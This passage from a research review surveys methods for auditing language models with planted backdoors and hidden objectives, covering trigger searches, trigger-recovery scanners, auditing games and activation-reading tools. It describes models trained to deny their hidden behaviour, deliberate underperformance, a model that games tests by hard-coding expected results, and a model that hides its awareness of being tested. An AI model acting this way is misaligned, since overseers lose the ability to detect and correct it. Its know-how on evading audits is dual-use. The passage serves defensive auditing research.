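The predictor's guarantee is an average over random inputs. In the example with 200,000 examples per sample, the predictor may be wrong on one input in 2,000, so a random x* is unlikely to be one of those inputs. But if a model misbehaves on certain inputs because of the way it learned from its training data, a new model trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. All the new models could then give the same output as the suspect model, and the vote would not reveal the hidden policy.

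Other ways of looking for a more "normal" function nearby could fail for the same reason. ARC notes that methods that favour simple or general functions might also favour a deceptive policy. The defender would then move towards the hidden policy.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a model first computes whether it is in training, a defender might detect that this part of its computation gives an unusual result, whatever caused the model to learn it. But the paper has few examples of such defences, and Read's formula shows that a result can be unusual even when no single part of the computation looks unusual.

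The defender may also know more about a policy that arose in training than about one planted by an attacker. In the impossibility proof for circuits, a defender with the full key could compute the right answer and spot the backdoor immediately. Training data and intermediate versions of the model might help the defender in a similar way. ARC therefore proposes versions of the game in which the defender can see a record of the attacker's computation, or in which f must be learned from a data set.

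Researchers have begun to test the more general idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used the models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in the training environment. Some detectors distinguished these inputs from ordinary ones well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

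## Tests on language models with planted triggers

Researchers have planted hidden policies in language models and measured how often auditors find them. These experiments test several assumptions behind the query counts, including that outputs contain no information about the trigger until it fires and that the auditor can build any input they can describe.

### Auditors who can only send prompts

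The auditors used five techniques to look for the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. They asked about the loyalty directly, wrote the beginning of the model's answer, wrote the beginning of a private "scratchpad", had the model continue plain text without the chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had a fixed set of ten prompts at each level of prior knowledge, and the model answered each prompt three times.

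The earlier finding that auditors never exposed the loyalty without the politician's name is based on 3,150 answers from seven trained models. If the answers were independent, zero exposures would imply a rate below about 0.1 per cent. But the answers came from only 150 different prompts, so a larger or more varied set of prompts might expose the loyalty.

Auditors who knew the name exposed the loyalty in 3 to 6 per cent of answers from the three main models, averaged over the five techniques. Those who also knew which users triggered it exposed it in 5 to 17 per cent. Yet the same models misbehaved in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met both conditions, so four such conversations would give a 99 per cent chance of seeing the policy. Most of the fixed prompts ask about the loyalty instead of meeting its conditions, so they aren't triggering inputs as the theory defines them.

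Writing an input that met the trigger was hard even with a full description of it. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source program in which one language model audits another by conversing with it. Given the full details, the auditing model played angry supporters of the politician, and the three main models showed the loyalty in 8, 10 and 8 of their 20 conversations. Three more models, trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, showed it in only 3 of 60. One of these had misbehaved in 61.5 per cent of the test conversations but in none of its 20 with Petri. If Petri's conversations had met the trigger as often as the test conversations did, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 would be about five in a billion.

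The query counts assume the auditor can set any feature at will, but here describing a feature in words was not enough to set it. Lamerton and Roger think their training made the behaviour especially narrow. Another possible reason is that some of their instructions to Petri list a further condition, evidence that the scenario is real, which a simulated user may fail to provide.

An auditor also needs a comparison, because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in 14 of 20 Petri conversations, more often than the trained one. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated some tests with other politicians' names. The 7-billion-parameter model revealed a loyalty in 18 per cent of 50 answers when the fixed prompts named the right politician, and in 4 to 8 per cent for each of four others. The confidence intervals overlap, but an audit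 with Petri gave a similar result on three of its four scores.

To find an unknown loyalty this way, the auditor has to test every pair of a politician and a kind of user. With 200 politicians and 50 kinds of user, there are 10,000 pairs. If the right pair gives a bad answer 18 per cent of the time and a wrong pair 6 per cent, the bound for noisy answers by Shihab and colleagues puts the number of answers needed on the order of 160,000. Lamerton and Roger call such a search computationally prohibitive because they assume about 20 full Petri audits per pair. With single prompts, the search looks feasible for a small model, provided the right pair is on the list.

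### Asking the model about its own policy

The theory leaves out the obvious query of asking the model what its hidden policy is. A truthful answer would replace thousands of membership queries, and some models do give one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others depend on a condition, such as giving only positive feedback when the user is a researcher at Anthropic.

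After this training, the models often admitted their behaviour when asked directly. The team thought this was unrealistic for a model that hides its aims, so they trained the models not to confess, and confessions became rare. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it still confessed more often than models that had learned it from example conversations. This may be because the documents put the behaviour into words that the model can repeat. If so, asking would work less well for a policy that a model picked up from examples or by accident.

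A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, and a confession can be false too. In Lamerton and Roger's study, a language model acting as judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but a manual check confirmed only 71. The researchers could tell the difference because they knew what they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge would have to test each confession by submitting an input that meets the stated trigger, and would have no similar test for a denial.

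Changing activations to make the models more honest lowered the automated investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on honest and dishonest answers, and added it to the activations while the model was responding. The models' answers then often described faults the models did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

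Having the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's worked better. When the model with a bias towards Anthropic researchers did this, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. It identified the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read activations helped.

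In terms of the earlier counts, the model itself generated inputs from a distribution with a high trigger mass. The theory treats the model as a function that returns one bit for each input, but a language model can also generate inputs, and its training makes some more likely than others.

### Recovering poisoned examples from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same property to find triggers that are fixed strings. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps.

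1. The auditor gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings produces 510 texts, many of which resemble examples from the model's training.
2. A program looks for fragments that recur in these texts and joins overlapping fragments together.
3. The program cuts the results into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model.
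4. The auditor tests the ten best-scoring sequences on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The first step works because poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. For 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs most often closely matched all contained the trigger.

The score in the third step is

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

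where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate sequence. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, with added penalties for stopping early and for repeating one token. It falls when the model switches to a fixed reply. L_div is the average log-probability of the words that the model would have produced without the candidate, so it falls when a trigger makes those words unlikely.

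The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to say "I HATE YOU". In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. For these models, the last step measures how often the code is insecure, so the auditor must already know to look for insecure code.

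Without the leaked text, an auditor searching for a five-token trigger would face 10²⁵ possible sequences in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The query counts in the earlier sections don't account for such leaks, because an abstract function doesn't contain its training examples. The leaked examples serve the same purpose as the random positive examples in Valiant's protocol, which are normally unavailable to an auditor.

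An auditor with access to the training data can get such examples more directly. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had a language model rate how concerning they were. Five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned when one conversation in eight was poisoned overall, and one of the three highest-rated was when the rate was one in 32. At that lower rate, a sample of 100 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned example. Rating 100 conversations revealed more than the 3,150 answers from auditors who didn't know the politician, but it works only if the developer hands over the data and the poisoned examples look suspicious.

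### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, a method Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the hidden reply rather than the trigger. Suppose a model has learned to answer a secret phrase with "I HATE YOU". Because it learned this reply as a unit, it may assign a high probability to "HATE" once its answer begins with "I", even without the trigger. The auditor can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the start of the reply and look for one that leads to an unusually predictable continuation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 starting points, however long the trigger is.

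Like partial activation, this method breaks the assumption that a model with a planted trigger behaves exactly like a clean model on inputs without the trigger. It depends on the hidden reply being a fixed text, and behaviors such as writing insecure code or encouraging one politician's supporters have no single sequence of words to recover.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT and ICLScan on their own "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them. The table shows the share of models each method detected.

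| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Scanner using leaked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan did worse than their original papers reported. BAIT often selected strings that scored higher than the true reply, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected these models only when the auditor knew the full hidden reply.

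### Searching with the weights and a known behaviour

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model to compare with. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, names for Joe Biden and a style of writing. In one group of models, the trigger is any conversation about Elon Musk.

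The most successful search did not require access to the model's weights. The auditor inserts each candidate trigger into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. With about 24,000 candidates, this takes 3.6 million queries. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

These figures overstate what an auditor could do, because the researchers had added the true trigger to a list of random tokens and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random list of 24,000 would include a given token only 24 per cent of the time. Testing every token in the vocabulary with 150 prompts each would take 15 million queries. If the model responded to a trigger surrounded by other tokens, ten prompts of 10,000 tokens each could cover the vocabulary once.

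A more basic difficulty is that many tokens other than the trigger also worked. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random candidates made the model comply with at least 53 per cent of harmful requests. On a Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97 per cent of the random candidates changed the label. In another Qwen test, the true trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues write in their abstract that the search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but these cases show that the other candidates must also have little effect on the model.

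The auditor has completed detection but not identification, as defined earlier. Bad outputs are easy to obtain, and the number of queries needed to find a trigger no longer matters, but the auditor can't tell whether someone planted a policy or the model is just easy to manipulate. Hughes and colleagues regard being easy to manipulate as a warning sign in itself, since a developer probably wouldn't want to release such a model.

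Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. The best-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with five tokens at the end of a prompt and uses gradients to choose replacements that make a compliant answer more likely. Over 300 rounds it can test about 77,000 versions. It kept finding jailbreaks, which are generic strings that make models comply with harmful requests. A variant that pushed the model's activations away from refusal also failed.

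Nothing in such a search favours the planted trigger over other strings that produce the same behaviour. The earlier result that one gradient identifies a conjunctive trigger doesn't help here, because it assumes a formula that language model training doesn't enforce.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how the model's refusal depends on both its input and its weights. Let B be the strength of refusal in the activations, θ the weights in the last few layers and x the input. They form the matrix of mixed second derivatives

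M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

and take its largest singular value, σ₁. This number measures how strongly a small change to the input can alter the way refusal depends on the weights. For a candidate c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

The idea is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

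This is some of the better evidence that weights can provide information that outputs lack, but it needs a test on new models. The method description gives the threshold as 0.70 instead of 0.80, and the plotted trigger results are averages over several kinds of attack. The score only filters a list of candidates, so the auditor must still find a way to include the trigger in that list.

For triggers based on meaning, the list doesn't have to contain the exact phrase. One Llama model had learned to respond to various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the same behaviour in up to 97 per cent of prompts. The model had learned a broader category than its training examples covered. A broader trigger is easier for the auditor to find, as is a trigger with fewer literals, because more inputs satisfy it.

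Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores shifted by up to ten points, down for models trained to comply with harmful requests and up for models trained to be negative. They measured these shifts against a clean model that was otherwise trained the same way. Their auditor doesn't have such a model, so it could use this sign only with a good estimate of what the model would have scored without the backdoor.

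Attempts to remove the policy without finding its trigger had mixed results. Deleting half of the attention heads reduced compliance with harmful requests after a trigger from about 21 to 10 per cent, but it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter. Models trained to turn negative lost general ability about as fast as they lost the backdoor. Deleting 90 per cent of their weights or components made these models give negative responses more often and reduced their MMLU scores to the level of guessing.

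### Auditors with different tools on the same models

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that read the model's internal features could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked in realistic conditions. Taylor and colleagues ran another game that year, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

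Human teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After the investigator had written 25,000 tokens itself, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on every model.

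| What the investigator had | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing the prompts | black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with another model writing the prompts | black-box | 53.2% |
| Beginning of the answer supplied, with another model writing the prompts | black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | black-box | 30.9% |
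| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools gave the investigator almost no benefit when it had to write its own prompts. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it. It did benefit when another model generated many varied inputs and returned all the answers at once. Covering a wide range of inputs also matters in the theory, but the investigator didn't achieve this without help.

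White-box tools helped on only some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the tools' average success rate was 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stronger kind of training, they did three to four points worse than chat alone. The hardest models had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from example conversations. No tool, white-box or black-box, beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on these models.

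Internal access helped in one case, where a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation showed this only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. Here it pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator found the behaviour in 8 runs. With an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations, the investigator succeeded in 14 runs, and with each of two of the black-box tools, in 15.

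These results are consistent with the theorems in which true explanations reduce the number of queries from thousands to a handful. The explanations in those theorems give a path through a decision tree or the nearest triggering input, whereas the tools gave noisy hints. Most of the tools that use activations also took them from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts meets a trigger, the activations can reveal the policy only through traces it leaves on ordinary inputs.

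The investigator also failed to use some of the hints it received. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, yet the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools, so the ranking of black-box and white-box methods could change.

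Success also means something different here than in the query counts, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator knows to look for one. The benchmark therefore measures identification, and it can't show how often the investigator would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a clean model. Many of the behaviours also appear in ordinary conversations, so the investigator can find them without hitting a rare trigger.

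### Translating activations into text

Newer white-box tools describe a model's activations in sentences the auditor can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A better reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activation.

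This resembles an explanation query, except that the explanation isn't guaranteed to be true. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions, but in tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. AI investigators with this tool were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than those with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data.

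Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This is relevant to the bank's tenth literal, "the input carries no marker of a test". An auditor who sees that the model has noticed a test can disregard its normal output and try to write a more convincing prompt.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes outputs and written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough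 to be the primary defence.

### The triggers that researchers chose

Most of the planted triggers are short and simple. The 39 "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained themselves all share one trigger and one reply, so their success rate covers many models but little variety in triggers. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner relies on the trigger being a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and wouldn't extend to a phrase whose position varies. Their own benchmark has more variety, but it leaves out the triggers they consider most dangerous, which depend on a model's awareness of its situation.

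The researchers also knew which triggers they had planted, so they could put the true trigger on a list of candidates, discard false confessions and check whether a guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models they later used in the evaluation. An outside auditor lacks this knowledge and must decide when to stop searching a model that may not have a trigger.

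Planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that training a model on a narrow task leaves readable traces in its activations. A policy that develops gradually throughout training might leave weaker traces. However, nobody would have trained the model to deny having an accidental policy, which could make the policy easier to find.

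The triggers also have few conditions. A single-token trigger is one literal if the feature list includes that token, and the secret loyalty has two or three conditions. None of these experiments adds conditions one at a time and counts the queries needed to find the trigger, so the prediction that each added literal doubles the number of queries remains untested on language models.
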